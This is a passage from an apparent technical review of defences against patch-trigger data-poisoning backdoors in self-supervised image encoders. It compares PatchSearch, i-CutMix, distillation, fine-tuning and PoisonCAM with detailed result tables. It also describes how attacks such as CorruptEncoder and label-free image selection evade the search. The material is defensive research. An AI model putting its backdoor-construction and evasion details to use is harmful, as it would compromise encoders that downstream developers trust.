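| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0% | 0.7% | 35.3% | 61.5% | 60.6% |

Clean encoders have an attack success rate of 0.5% to 0.7% by this measure. Accuracy on images without the patch hardly changed. For ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, it was 70.2% after PatchSearch and 70.5% for the clean encoder. With the patch present, accuracy fell from about 70% to about 65% for both encoders, since the patch covers part of the picture.

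The results for single categories are also good. With ViT-B at 0.5%, false positives after PatchSearch ranged from about two for pirate ship to 128 for vacuum cleaner, but the clean encoder produced 114 for vacuum cleaner. The largest increase over the clean encoder was for laptop, from 39 false positives to 93.

At a 1% poison rate, the defended ViT-B encoders averaged 76 false positives on patched images, compared with 27 for the clean encoder. Some of this excess probably comes from the loss of training images in the target category rather than from a leftover backdoor. When every picture in that category carries the patch, a filter with 99% recall deletes almost all of them. The final encoder then trains on almost no images of tabby cats or gas masks, so it should be worse at telling them from other things, with or without the patch. False positives on unpatched images rose from 19 to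 43, which accounts for about half of the excess. The rest may come from the dozen or so poisoned images that the filter missed.

One entry in the BYOL results looks like a misprint. With laptop as the target, the patch reduced accuracy to 16.1%, the lowest of the ten categories, yet the table lists only 355.8 false positives. With vacuum cleaner as the target, there were 3,210 at an accuracy of 20.4%. Either the laptop patch sent most pictures to classes other than laptop, as one of the MSF triggers did, or the decimal point is misplaced and the count should be 3,558. If the count should be 3,558, the average attack on BYOL would be somewhat stronger than the table above shows.

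### i-CutMix

A developer can also weaken the backdoor with i-CutMix alone, without searching for poisoned images. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2020) developed this augmentation in *i-Mix* to improve accuracy, not security. They adapted CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one labelled image onto another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the visible areas. Unlabelled images have no labels to mix, so i-CutMix treats each image in a batch as its own class.

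Suppose a piece of a bus photograph covers 30% of a dog photograph. The encoder then has to match the composite to the other view of the dog with weight 0.7 and to the other view of the bus with weight 0.3. For images $x_i$ and $x_j$, the composite and its loss are

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j, \qquad \ell_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\,\ell(\tilde{x}, i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde{x}, j)$$

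The mask $M$ is 1 where $x_i$ stays visible and 0 inside the pasted rectangle. The method draws $\lambda$, the visible share of $x_i$, at random. The term $\ell(\tilde{x}, i)$ is the ordinary contrastive loss with the other view of image $i$ as the correct match. BYOL does not push other images away, so under BYOL the composite has to match a weighted mix of the two partner embeddings.

On ImageNet-100, Lee and colleagues raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v2 from 84.1% to 87.0%. The gain on the full ImageNet was only 0.4 points. Their other experiments also showed that the method helps most when training data are scarce.

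Tejankar and colleagues tried i-CutMix because CutMix had already proved useful against backdoors in supervised classifiers. They applied it alone and then with PatchSearch, using it only for the final encoder.

| Encoder and poison rate | Attack success, i-CutMix | Attack success, both | Patched accuracy, i-CutMix | Patched accuracy, both | Patched accuracy, clean encoder with i-CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
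| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 72.2% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3, 1.0% | 8.8% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2, 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL, 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 61.0% | 64.5% | 63.7% |

(For ViT-B at 0.5%, the main paper prints 242 false positives with i-CutMix, or 4.9%, but the ten category counts in the supplement average 232, or 4.7%.)

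Which defence looks better depends on the measure. i-CutMix alone gave ViT-B a patched accuracy of 72.2%, compared with 64.5% for PatchSearch alone, because it improves the encoder on all images. It also needs only one training run. But it left five to ten times as many successful attacks on ViT-B and BYOL as PatchSearch did, and it did much worse than its average on some targets. With vacuum cleaner as the target, 15% of attacks on ViT-B still succeeded, and with gas mask as the target, 19% of attacks on BYOL did. i-CutMix also doesn't give the developer a list of suspect images. The two defences combine well, so developers have little reason to choose only one.

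To find out why i-CutMix works, Tejankar and colleagues tested variants of it, using ViT-B with Rottweiler as the target. In one variant, they pasted pieces of other images but trained the encoder to match only the image underneath. In two others, they replaced the pasted piece with a black box or random noise.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Patched accuracy | False positives on patched images |
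|---|---|---|---|
| No i-CutMix | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 |
| Pasted pieces without the weighted loss | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 |
| Black box | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 |
| Random noise | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 |

Covering part of the image did almost nothing to stop the attack, and the pasted content has to come from a real image to work. The weighted loss seems to matter mainly for accuracy, and the attack was weakest without it.

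Tejankar and colleagues think that the pieces pasted in by i-CutMix force the encoder to use the whole picture, since any small region may belong to something else. To check this on encoders trained without poison, they scored every training image with PatchSearch and counted the false positives caused by its most influential patch. The strongest patch from a picture of a chime caused 690 false positives on a BYOL encoder, and the strongest from a meerkat picture caused 356. With i-CutMix, the maximum for these categories fell to 46 and 53. Summed over all categories, the influence of the strongest patches fell by 71% for BYOL and 45% for ViT-B.

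i-CutMix may also loosen the trigger's association with Rottweilers, as in the experiment in which Saha and colleagues spread a patch over all categories. Some of the pieces it cuts out of poisoned Rottweiler pictures include the trigger, so the trigger also appears on chairs and buses. This would explain why black boxes and noise fail. It would also explain why the attack was weakest without the weighted loss, because that loss still partly matches a bus carrying a piece of a poisoned picture to the Rottweiler it came from. No experiment has separated the two effects.

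### Trusted data and fine-tuning

Saha and colleagues had proposed a defence for developers who have some clean images. It uses knowledge distillation to train a new network, the student, to imitate the backdoored encoder, the teacher, using only clean images. For each image, the method computes how similar its embedding is to those of a random set of other images, called anchors, and turns the similarities into a probability distribution. Training brings the student's distribution close to the teacher's. The student therefore learns to reproduce the teacher's similarities between images, but has no examples from which to copy its response to the trigger.

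Tejankar and colleagues compared the two defences on ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 at a 1% poison rate, without i-CutMix. They took the distillation results from the earlier paper.

| Defence | Trusted share of the data | Accuracy on clean images | Patched accuracy | False positives on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean encoder | – | 49.9% | 47.0% | 23 |
| None, backdoored encoder | – | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
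| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | 0% | 49.4% | 45.9% | 50 |

Distillation removes the backdoor with every amount of trusted data, but the student becomes much less accurate as that amount shrinks. With 5% of the data, about 6,300 images, the student was less accurate on patched images than the backdoored encoder it was meant to replace. Even with 25%, about 32,000 verified images, it was about five points less accurate than the encoder PatchSearch produced without trusted data. Distillation with 25% did leave slightly fewer false positives. That comparison is a little unfair to PatchSearch, since its encoder produced 40 false positives even on images without the patch, probably because the filter had removed nearly the whole target category.

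Developers can try to erase the backdoor by fine-tuning the whole network on the labelled data for their task, which are usually clean, instead of fitting a linear classifier to frozen embeddings. For ViT-B at a 0.5% poison rate, fine-tuning reduced the average number of false positives from 1,709 to 686 and raised patched accuracy from 46.9% to 63.3%, but the attack success rate was still 14%, which is far from safe. A higher learning rate would erase more of the backdoor, but Tejankar and colleagues point out that it would also erase much of what the encoder had learned from the unlabelled images. Fine-tuning also produces separate weights for every task, which removes part of the benefit of a general encoder, and some tasks have too few labels for it.

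PatchSearch adds some benefit when combined with other defences. An encoder trained with PatchSearch and i-CutMix reached 74.2% patched accuracy with a linear classifier and 76.6% after fine-tuning, with 17 false positives.

These results also help explain why the masked autoencoder resisted the attack, which Saha and colleagues had left unexplained. MoCo v3 on the same architecture still had 686 false positives after fine-tuning, while the masked autoencoder had only 98. The MoCo v3 figure covers ten target categories and the masked autoencoder figure only four, and Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned the masked autoencoder for three times as many epochs. Even so, architecture and fine-tuning do not seem to explain all of its resistance, so the training method probably matters.

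Switching to masked autoencoders as a defence would sacrifice a lot of accuracy when labels are scarce. With 1% of the labels, a poisoned masked autoencoder reached 65.7% accuracy on clean images, while MoCo v3 defended by PatchSearch and i-CutMix reached 78.2% with fewer false positives. With 10% of the labels, the gap on clean images shrank to less than a point, but the defended MoCo v3 was still more accurate on patched images, at 83.0% compared with 75.6%. The publicly released encoders trained on the full ImageNet follow the same pattern. MoCo v3 led by 13 points with 1% of the labels, and the masked autoencoder led by half a point with all of them.

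### Other triggers and other datasets

Most of the remaining tests use only one or two target categories, which makes them less reliable than the averages over ten categories. The attack's strength on a given category can vary greatly between studies. Using BYOL with vacuum cleaner as the target, the same poison rate and the same kind of network, Saha and colleagues counted 289 false positives, while Tejankar and colleagues counted 3,210.

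PatchSearch still worked against larger triggers. With BYOL and Rottweiler as the target, a 75-pixel patch (11% of the picture) caused 1,588 false positives, and a 100-pixel patch (20%) caused 2,482. PatchSearch, with a suitably enlarged window, reduced these counts to 25 and 35. In both cases, patched accuracy was about a point higher than the clean encoder's. Tejankar and colleagues dropped the margin for these patches, so they could sit at the edge of the picture.

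Another way to strengthen the attack is to paste the same patch five times on every poisoned image, covering about a quarter of it. This raised average false positives for ViT-B only moderately, from 1,709 to 1,997, and PatchSearch reduced them to 42. Repeating the patch should not make it harder to find, since a window around any copy contains the whole trigger.

The main experiments assume that the target category is one of the 100 classes in the training set. But people often use encoders for quite different tasks, and an attacker can target one of those. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes. They pasted a trigger on 700 photographs of one dish and added them to ImageNet-100, for a poison rate of about 0.5%. They then trained a BYOL encoder on the enlarged set and used it to classify food. They did this separately for chicken curry,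 steak, panna cotta and deviled eggs.

The attack worked better here than on ImageNet-100. On average, 3,127 of the 5,000 patched photographs of other dishes were classified as the target dish, and 4,317 were when the target was deviled eggs. Patched accuracy fell from 39.4% to 12.4%. PatchSearch removed 99.7% of the poisoned photographs with a precision of 54.8%. This restored patched accuracy to 40.7% and left 32 false positives, compared with 28 for a clean encoder. False positives on photographs without the patch hardly rose, unlike in the ViT-B test at a 1% poison rate. This fits the explanation above, because the clean encoder used for comparison had not seen the dish during training either.

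CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. With an 8-pixel trigger and airplane as the target, the attack on BYOL raised false positives from 741 to 6,187 out of a possible 9,000, and PatchSearch reduced them to 816. The poisoned images were so concentrated that deleting the 10% of clusters with the highest scores removed all of them, so the poison classifier was unnecessary. If those clusters were of average size, this deleted about 5,000 images to remove 250 poisoned ones, but accuracy on clean images fell by only half a point.

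### Clean training sets and running time

A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned may run PatchSearch as a precaution. On unpoisoned ImageNet-100 with ViT-B, it removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2% on clean images and from 64.6% to 63.2% on patched ones.

This is more than five times the number of clean images that PatchSearch deletes when there is an attack, probably because the harmless top patches show textures and objects that occur in many pictures. The loss of 1.3 points is tolerable, and a developer who checks the patches first can avoid it. Training the final encoder with i-CutMix would more than make up for the loss with ViT-B, but probably not with BYOL, where i-CutMix barely changed accuracy on clean images.

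The search adds only an hour and a half, but the procedure also requires training two encoders, one to search with and one to keep, at about 16 hours each. The total is therefore about 33 hours instead of 16, unless the developer has already trained an encoder on the suspect data.

Stopping the first encoder's training early would save some of this time. The Rottweiler backdoor in BYOL peaked at 60 epochs, when the encoder's accuracy on clean images was only 53%, compared with 66% at the end of training, so a poor encoder can already have a strong backdoor. If half of the training is enough, the total would drop to about 25 hours. Tejankar and colleagues measured how well the attack worked on these half-trained encoders but did not report how well PatchSearch performed with them.

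### When the search comes up short

The search did badly with MoCo v2, where on average only 52.5% of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned, compared with 99.5% for BYOL on the same architecture.

Restricting the selection to the highest-ranked images did not help, as 52% of the top five were poisoned, compared with 55% of the top ten. These similar percentages suggest that the search worked well for some target categories and failed completely for others, because a search that was mediocre for every target would normally have a higher share of poisoned images at the very top of its ranking. This is plausible given how much the strength of the backdoors varied, from 103 false positives for ambulance to 1,902 for tabby cat.

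The good results for MoCo v2 in the tables above rely on filtering with ViT-B. They show that one encoder can clean the data for another, but not that every encoder can do this. A developer who searched only with MoCo v2 might find 20 harmless patches and conclude that the data were clean, although an attack on ambulance would still succeed about 2% of the time and one on pirate ship 12% of the time.

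Poor settings, like a weak backdoor, can make PatchSearch miss poisoned images. With ambulance as the target, ViT-B as the search encoder and 100 clusters, Tejankar and colleagues tried 24 combinations of the other settings, and in 15 of them none of the top 20 images was poisoned. With 1,000 clusters, all 20 were poisoned in 18 of 24 combinations, and in the worst case 20% were. A developer without labels cannot compute these percentages, so it seems wise to use many clusters and to repeat the search with a second encoder before trusting a negative result. The published success rates may also be hard to match, as Qian and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 4.8% after PatchSearch in their re-run.

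## PoisonCAM: finding the trigger by covering parts of the image

Qian and colleagues blame Grad-CAM for the poor results of their PatchSearch re-run. In the heatmaps they show, the highlighted regions are scattered and often miss the trigger, so PatchSearch cuts out harmless parts of the image. Their method, PoisonCAM, keeps most of PatchSearch but finds the window to cut out by covering parts of the image and checking how its embedding changes.

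### Black squares at random positions

Like PatchSearch, PoisonCAM starts with an encoder trained on the suspect data and k-means clusters of its embeddings. It makes 256 copies of an image and blacks out one $w \times w$ square at a random position in each. It then embeds every copy and records the copy's cluster and distance from that cluster's centre. A copy should stay in the image's usual cluster if the trigger is still visible, but move to another cluster, or at least farther from the centre, if the square hides the trigger.

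Let $m_j$ be the $j$-th mask, a grid with the value 1 inside the black square and 0 elsewhere. Let $\eta_j$ be the cluster of the masked copy, $d_j$ its distance from the centre, and $\eta^*$ the cluster that most copies fall into. PoisonCAM rescales the distances to run from 0 to 1 and gives each mask an outlier score $a_j$:

$$d^n_j = \frac{d_j - \min_k d_k}{\max_k d_k - \min_k d_k}, \qquad a_j = \begin{cases} d^n_j & \text{if } \eta_j = \eta^* \\ 1 & \text{if } \eta_j \neq \eta^* \end{cases}$$

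The attention map $A$ gives each pixel the average score of the masks that covered it:

$$A = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, a_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

The division is pixel by pixel. The candidate trigger is the $w \times w$ window with the highest total attention.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoned Rottweiler picture lies in cluster 412 and that PoisonCAM uses only four masks.

| Mask | What it hides | Cluster | Distance from centre | Outlier score |
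|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of the lawn | 412 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | The dog's head | 412 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | One ear and the left half of the trigger | 412 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 4 | The whole trigger | 87 | 0.60 | 1 |

Mask 4 would score 1 at any distance, because it changed the cluster. The left half of the trigger lies under masks 3 and 4, so its attention is (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88. The right half lies only under mask 4 and gets 1. The ear gets 0.5, the rest of the head 0.25 and the lawn 0. With so few masks the map is coarse, and the strip of background that mask 4 hid along with the trigger also gets 1. With 256 masks, other squares cover that strip without touching the trigger and lower its average.

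Few of the 256 squares hide a whole trigger. If 60-pixel squares are placed uniformly on a 224-pixel image, about 34 cover any given pixel near the middle, but on average only one covers all of a 50-pixel trigger. About a third of poisoned images would have no such square. Around 25 squares cover at least half of the trigger, so the method depends largely on what happens when the trigger is partly hidden, which is why the distances matter as well as the cluster changes.

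Qian and colleagues expect an image to move from the target category to its true category when its trigger is hidden. In the pasted-patch attack these are the same category, since the poisoned pictures show Rottweilers. The method can still work because k-means makes about ten clusters per class, so an image can move from a cluster of patched Rottweilers to one of ordinary Rottweilers. But if patched and ordinary Rottweilers share a cluster, hiding the patch may not change the image's cluster, and hiding the dog could move the embedding further.

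### Scoring and cost

PoisonCAM also counts cluster changes differently. The PatchSearch poison score includes only flip test images that move into the source image's own cluster. In PoisonCAM, a move to any other cluster counts:

$$\mathrm{score}(x_i) = \sum_{x \in X^f} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y(x \oplus t_i) \neq y(x)\,\big]$$

In the earlier invented example, pasting the trigger moved 430 flip test images into the poisoned image's cluster, 150 into nearby clusters with patched Rottweilers and 60 elsewhere. The new rule counts all of them, which raises the trigger's score from 430 to 640. The piece of keyboard moved three images into its own cluster and 67 into others, so its score rises from 3 to 70. The new rule no longer lowers a trigger's score when its poisoned images are split between clusters, but it also raises the scores of harmless patches that hide the subject of a photograph. The trigger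 still ranks first here, but its score is now about nine times the keyboard's, down from more than a hundred times.

The other change is that a cluster's score is now the sum of its sampled images' scores instead of the highest one. With two images per round, this should rarely matter, although two fairly influential clean patches could now outrank one weak trigger. The iterative search and the poison classifier are otherwise unchanged, including their default settings.

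Covering parts of the image takes more compute than Grad-CAM, but the increase is small relative to the rest of the search. PoisonCAM needs 256 forward passes per image to find the window, on top of the 1,000 that both methods need for the flip test. The search scores roughly 8,000 images, so the total rises from 8 million passes to 10 million. PatchSearch took an hour and a half, and PoisonCAM would probably take just under two hours on the same hardware.

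### Results on ImageNet-100 and STL-10

Qian and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet-100 with the usual ten target categories. They also tested them with bird, car and deer as targets on STL-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For STL-10, they poisoned 250 of 5,000 training images, a much higher rate of 5%. The table shows how well the filters worked, with the original PatchSearch results from Tejankar and colleagues for comparison.

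| Dataset and poison rate | Method | Recall | Precision | Images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PatchSearch, original tests | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PatchSearch, re-run | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PatchSearch, original tests | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PatchSearch, re-run | 99.0% | 20.9% | 11,175 |
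| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PoisonCAM | 99.1% | 64.4% | 2,187 |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PatchSearch, re-run | 98.5% | 62.5% | 774 |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PoisonCAM | 99.1% | 78.6% | 332 |

(For the 1% rate and STL-10, these figures follow the paper's per-category results, which differ slightly from its summary table.)

PoisonCAM did far better than the re-run on ImageNet-100. At a 0.5% poison rate, the re-run deleted about 12,260 clean images, a tenth of the training set, while PoisonCAM deleted about 930.

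On STL-10, nearly all of the difference comes from the car target, for which the re-run deleted 1,755 images, more than a third of the training set, and PoisonCAM deleted 441. The methods were almost equal on the other two targets. Precision for bird was 80.7% in the re-run and 83.7% with PoisonCAM, and for deer it was 92.7% and 96.2%.

Qian and colleagues then retrained encoders on the filtered data.

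| Dataset and poison rate | Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Patched accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | None | 69.3% | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PatchSearch, re-run | 66.9% | 58.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 69.7% | 63.2% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | None | 69.2% | 37.0% | 50.4% |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PatchSearch, re-run | 67.4% | 60.6% | 2.0% |
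| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | PoisonCAM | 69.2% | 62.7% | 1.1% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | None | 63.7% | 45.3% | 31.7% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PatchSearch, re-run | 62.8% | 46.4% | 5.1% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | PoisonCAM | 64.0% | 51.9% | 4.1% |

The 4.8% average for the re-run hides a split between targets. Attacks still succeeded 24.5% of the time for laptop, 15.1% for pirate ship and 3.5% for ambulance. These were the three categories where the filter missed many poisoned images:

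| Target | Poisoned images missed by the re-run | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, re-run | Attack success, PoisonCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | about 205 | 52.4% | 24.5% | 2.4% |
| Pirate ship | about 302 | 22.2% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Ambulance | about 445 | 9.6% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

For the other seven targets, the re-run found at least 96.8% of the poisoned images and reduced attack success to 2.1% or less. It stopped those attacks about as well as PoisonCAM did, but deleted between 4,785 and 19,798 images. These deletions reduced accuracy on clean images, where the re-run's encoders averaged 2.4 points below the undefended ones.

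On STL-10, both methods stopped most attacks but did not fully restore patched accuracy. With car as the target, PoisonCAM reduced attack success from 41.3% to 3.1%, but patched accuracy rose only from 41.2% to 43.6%. Without a clean encoder for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining loss occurs because the patch covers part of a small image.

The developer can train the final encoder with i-CutMix after either filter. The ImageNet-100 encoders in the table were probably trained without it, since their accuracy on clean images is close to the 70% that Tejankar and colleagues measured without i-CutMix and well below the 75% they measured with it. i-CutMix should work as well with PoisonCAM as with PatchSearch, because the two filters leave very similar training sets.

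### Several triggers, masking styles and settings

An attacker might plant several backdoors at once. Qian and colleagues tested this by giving the Rottweiler and tabby cat classes a trigger each, then adding the ambulance class with a third. They measured the catch rate, which is the share of the real trigger that each candidate window contained. They also measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the window and trigger divided by the total area they cover. A 60-pixel window that contains a whole 50-pixel trigger has a catch rate of 100% but an intersection over union of only 69%, because the window is larger than the trigger.

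PoisonCAM had a higher catch rate than PatchSearch at every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 500 candidates. For both methods, the windows became less accurate further down the ranking. This test covers the search step, so a good catch rate does not guarantee that the poison classifier finds the images for every trigger. If one trigger dominates the top 20, the classifier gets few or no examples of the others.

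The tests of masking styles and search settings used only Rottweiler at a 0.5% poison rate. One test compared three ways of covering the square: blacking out all of it, alternate blocks like a chessboard, or a random half of the blocks. The two partial styles were meant to break up the trigger while leaving more of an ordinary object visible. Complete covering worked best, with a catch rate close to 100% for the top 20 to top 100 candidates and the highest precision for the resulting classifier. Partial covering probably did worse because an encoder can still recognise the trigger from the visible blocks.

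In PoisonCAM, the window size $w$ sets the size of both the black squares and the candidate trigger. When Qian and colleagues varied it from 40 to 80 pixels, the catch rate and precision first rose and then fell, while recall stayed fairly stable. They chose 60 pixels. All of these sizes are close to the 50-pixel trigger, so we can learn little from them about how PoisonCAM performs when a defender's guess at the trigger size is far off. A square much smaller than the trigger cannot cover all of it, so a small window, which already hurts PatchSearch, may weaken PoisonCAM's search too.

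More masks improved the windows and the classifier up to a point, after which only the running time grew. As the number of clusters increased from 100 to 2,000, the search also got better at finding windows that contained some part of a trigger, until the gain levelled off.

They also measured how backdoors develop during training for two other targets. With laptop as the target, the trigger caused 2,390 false positives after 60 epochs and 2,593 after 200. With goose, it caused 566 after 60, 1,223 after 100 and 1,758 after 200. The goose backdoor was still weak at 60 epochs, like the ambulance backdoor that Tejankar and colleagues tracked.

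The poison classifier still missed images in which the trigger looked unusually large or small. The search also had trouble with triggers that covered much of the image, and it sometimes picked regions that only resembled the trigger. Honeycombs and similar patterns influenced the encoder so strongly that they acted as natural triggers. A developer who inspects the top patches could probably recognise a honeycomb, but an automatic filter would treat it as poison.

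### Two accounts of PatchSearch

PoisonCAM's large advantage over PatchSearch depends on the re-run of PatchSearch. Compared with PatchSearch's original figures, PoisonCAM has the same recall, and its precision is one percentage point higher at a 0.5% poison rate and five points higher at 1%. At the 0.5% rate, attack success after filtering is 0.7% for PoisonCAM and 0.8% in the original PatchSearch tests. The two groups each trained their own encoders, so differences this small do not show that either method is better.

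The disagreement is sharpest for Rottweiler. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues reported in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning (Supplementary Material)* that all of the top 20 images were poisoned in the default setting. In the re-run, two of the top 20 and only three of the top 100 were poisoned. With PoisonCAM, 19 of the top 20 and 96 of the top 100 were poisoned. The abstract compares 96% accuracy for PoisonCAM with 3% for PatchSearch, and these figures are the top-100 results for this single category.

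The original PatchSearch tests averaged 73.5% accuracy in the top 100 patches across ten categories, so PoisonCAM might keep finding real triggers further down the ranking. But a result for one category is not enough to show this. The default filter also uses only the top 20 patches, for which the original tests averaged 96.5% accuracy.

The few correct patches in the re-run may explain why its recall was high but its precision very low. For Rottweiler, the filter found 97.1% of the poisoned images but deleted 8,449 images overall. The two real triggers among the 20 patches may have been enough to train the classifier to recognize the trigger, while the 18 harmless patches may have trained it to flag thousands of clean images. This would also fit the original test on an unpoisoned training set, where all the patches were harmless and the filter deleted about 6,000 images.

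The cause of the disagreement is unknown. A weak backdoor can make PatchSearch fail, as it did with MoCo v2, but it cannot explain the Rottweiler result, because the undefended Rottweiler attack succeeded 63.9% of the time in the re-run, compared with 28.5% in the original tests. The high success rate also makes it unlikely that Qian and colleagues accidentally left i-CutMix on while training the search encoder, since i-CutMix would have suppressed the backdoor. For ambulance and pickup truck, the undefended attack was weaker in the re-run, at under 10% compared with 15% to 16% in the original tests, which may have contributed to the poor search results for those classes.

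Differences in training might have made Grad-CAM's heatmaps less useful on the new encoders without weakening the attack, though nobody has tested this. UCDvision's *PatchSearch*, the method's public code repository, recommends adjusting the batch size and learning rate to the hardware. Tejankar and colleagues trained ViT-B on eight A100 GPUs with a batch size of 1,024, while Qian and colleagues ran their experiments on four RTX 3090s, which have less memory. Qian and colleagues' undefended encoders were also about a point less accurate on clean images.

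The settings are a less likely explanation, since both papers give a window of 60 pixels, 1,000 clusters and 1,000 flip test images, and the repository's example uses the same values. Tejankar and colleagues also found that the top 20 images for Rottweiler were all poisoned when they reduced the flip test set to 32 images, so their search was not sensitive to every setting. A wrong window size could still have had an effect if the two experiments used images of different resolutions, because a 60-pixel window would then cover a different share of the picture.

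A difference in code is also possible. PatchSearch needs a modified version of a Grad-CAM library because the standard version does not return the encoder's output. The search script also stores embeddings and poison scores for reuse, so files left over from another encoder would spoil a new search. These are only guesses. The re-run's code was probably not broken throughout, since it got good results for bird and deer on STL-10 and 63.5% precision for vacuum cleaner at a 1% poison rate.

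If the re-run was faithful, PatchSearch is sensitive to details of encoder training that a developer cannot easily check, and covering parts of the image is a more reliable way to find the window. If the re-run contained a mistake, PoisonCAM has matched PatchSearch while using slightly more computation. Even a faithful re-run would not show that the masks alone caused the improvement, because PoisonCAM also changed the poison score and the cluster score. Separating these effects would require swapping only the window-finding step and running both versions on the same encoders, including those from the original tests.

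Part of this check is easy to set up because UCDvision's published example commands use the Rottweiler target and trigger on which the two groups disagree. However, the repository has no numbered releases to show which version a later group used. PatchSearch appeared at CVPR 2023, a computer vision conference. According to the PoisonCAM manuscript, it has been submitted to the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes journals, and its code, data and trained models will be released once it is accepted. Other groups have also run PatchSearch, but against attacks that plant the patch differently.

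## CorruptEncoder and other attacks that keep a visible patch

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on attacks that paste a patch on ordinary pictures of the target category. An attacker can keep the patch but change the pictures under it, which may stop the poisoned images from sharing clusters. PatchSearch works well against one such change and poorly against two others.

### Poisoned images chosen without labels

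The pasted-patch attack needs hundreds of pictures that the attacker knows show the same thing. In *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has a copy of an unlabelled dataset but cannot label it. This attacker uses an existing encoder to find a group of similar images and pastes a fixed patch on them. One version takes the group from a k-means cluster. The other, contrastive selection, looks for images that closely resemble each other and differ as much as possible from the rest of the dataset.

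On ImageNet-100, 94.3% of the images chosen by clustering belonged to a single class, as did 99.7% of those chosen by contrastive selection. The attacker cannot pick the target class in advance, so Wang and colleagues measured attack success for whichever class received the most patched images. They poisoned 0.6% of the training set.

| How the attacker chose the images | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PatchSearch | Patched accuracy, no defence | Patched accuracy, PatchSearch |
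|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means cluster | 40.3% | 2.4% | 34.7% | 56.0% |
| Contrastive selection | 74.5% | 2.4% | 19.3% | 55.9% |
| With labels | 53.5% or 75.0% | 1.7% | 30.4% or 18.6% | 55.9% |

The undefended figures come from SimCLR encoders, which are as accurate on clean images as the defended ones. The attack with labels has two undefended figures because Wang and colleagues tried it on two target classes.

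PatchSearch stopped all of these attacks. Wang and colleagues also put the patch on randomly chosen images, which barely works as an attack, and measured 1.2% success and 58.5% patched accuracy. Compared with that baseline, the defended encoders were close to harmless. Fine-tuning the whole network on labelled data was much less effective, and the attack using contrastive selection still had a 24.6% success rate.

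Wang and colleagues conclude that their attacks resist PatchSearch better than the attack with labels. The difference is 0.7 percentage points, or about 35 of 4,950 test images, which is too small to be strong evidence without repeated runs.

The result makes sense because an attacker without labels has to choose images that an encoder already represents similarly, and k-means will tend to put those images in the same few clusters. The poisoned images are therefore as easy to find as before, even though the attacker needs less information.

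### An object and a trigger in unrelated scenes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, proposed CorruptEncoder, an attack that places the trigger and an object from the target category in separate parts of an unrelated scene, such as a kitchen or a street. One random crop of the poisoned image may then contain the object and another the trigger, and contrastive training pulls their embeddings together. CorruptEncoder relies on these mismatched crops, which Saha and colleagues had found to contribute little to the pasted-patch attack.

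Zhang and colleagues used only three pictures of the target category to make 650 poisoned images, again 0.5% of an ImageNet-100 training set. They trained a ResNet-18 with MoCo v2 and tested it on 100 other ImageNet classes. When the target was African hunting dog, CorruptEncoder succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the pasted-patch attack.

Other groups found CorruptEncoder less dependable. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, re-ran an improved version of the attack and measured 55.1% success with MoCo v2 and 20.4% with BYOL. Success often reached 60% to 80% within the first 100 epochs and then declined. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, compared six poisoning attacks in one framework and found CorruptEncoder highly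 sensitive to the task the encoder is later used for.

Even so, PatchSearch has trouble with CorruptEncoder. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it removed 83.7% of the poisoned images from the pasted-patch attack but only 37.1% of those from CorruptEncoder. (It removed almost none when they replaced the patch with a faint pattern blended into the picture.) They explain the lower rate for CorruptEncoder in one sentence, saying that the irrelevant backgrounds add diverse features to the patches that contain the trigger.

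### What varied scenes could do to the search

The explanation is plausible, and it could first matter during clustering. In the pasted-patch attack, every poisoned image shows the target category, so even an image whose trigger has little effect stays in one of about ten clusters. If the encoder responds to the scenes in CorruptEncoder's poisoned images, those images have no comparable shared content to keep them together.

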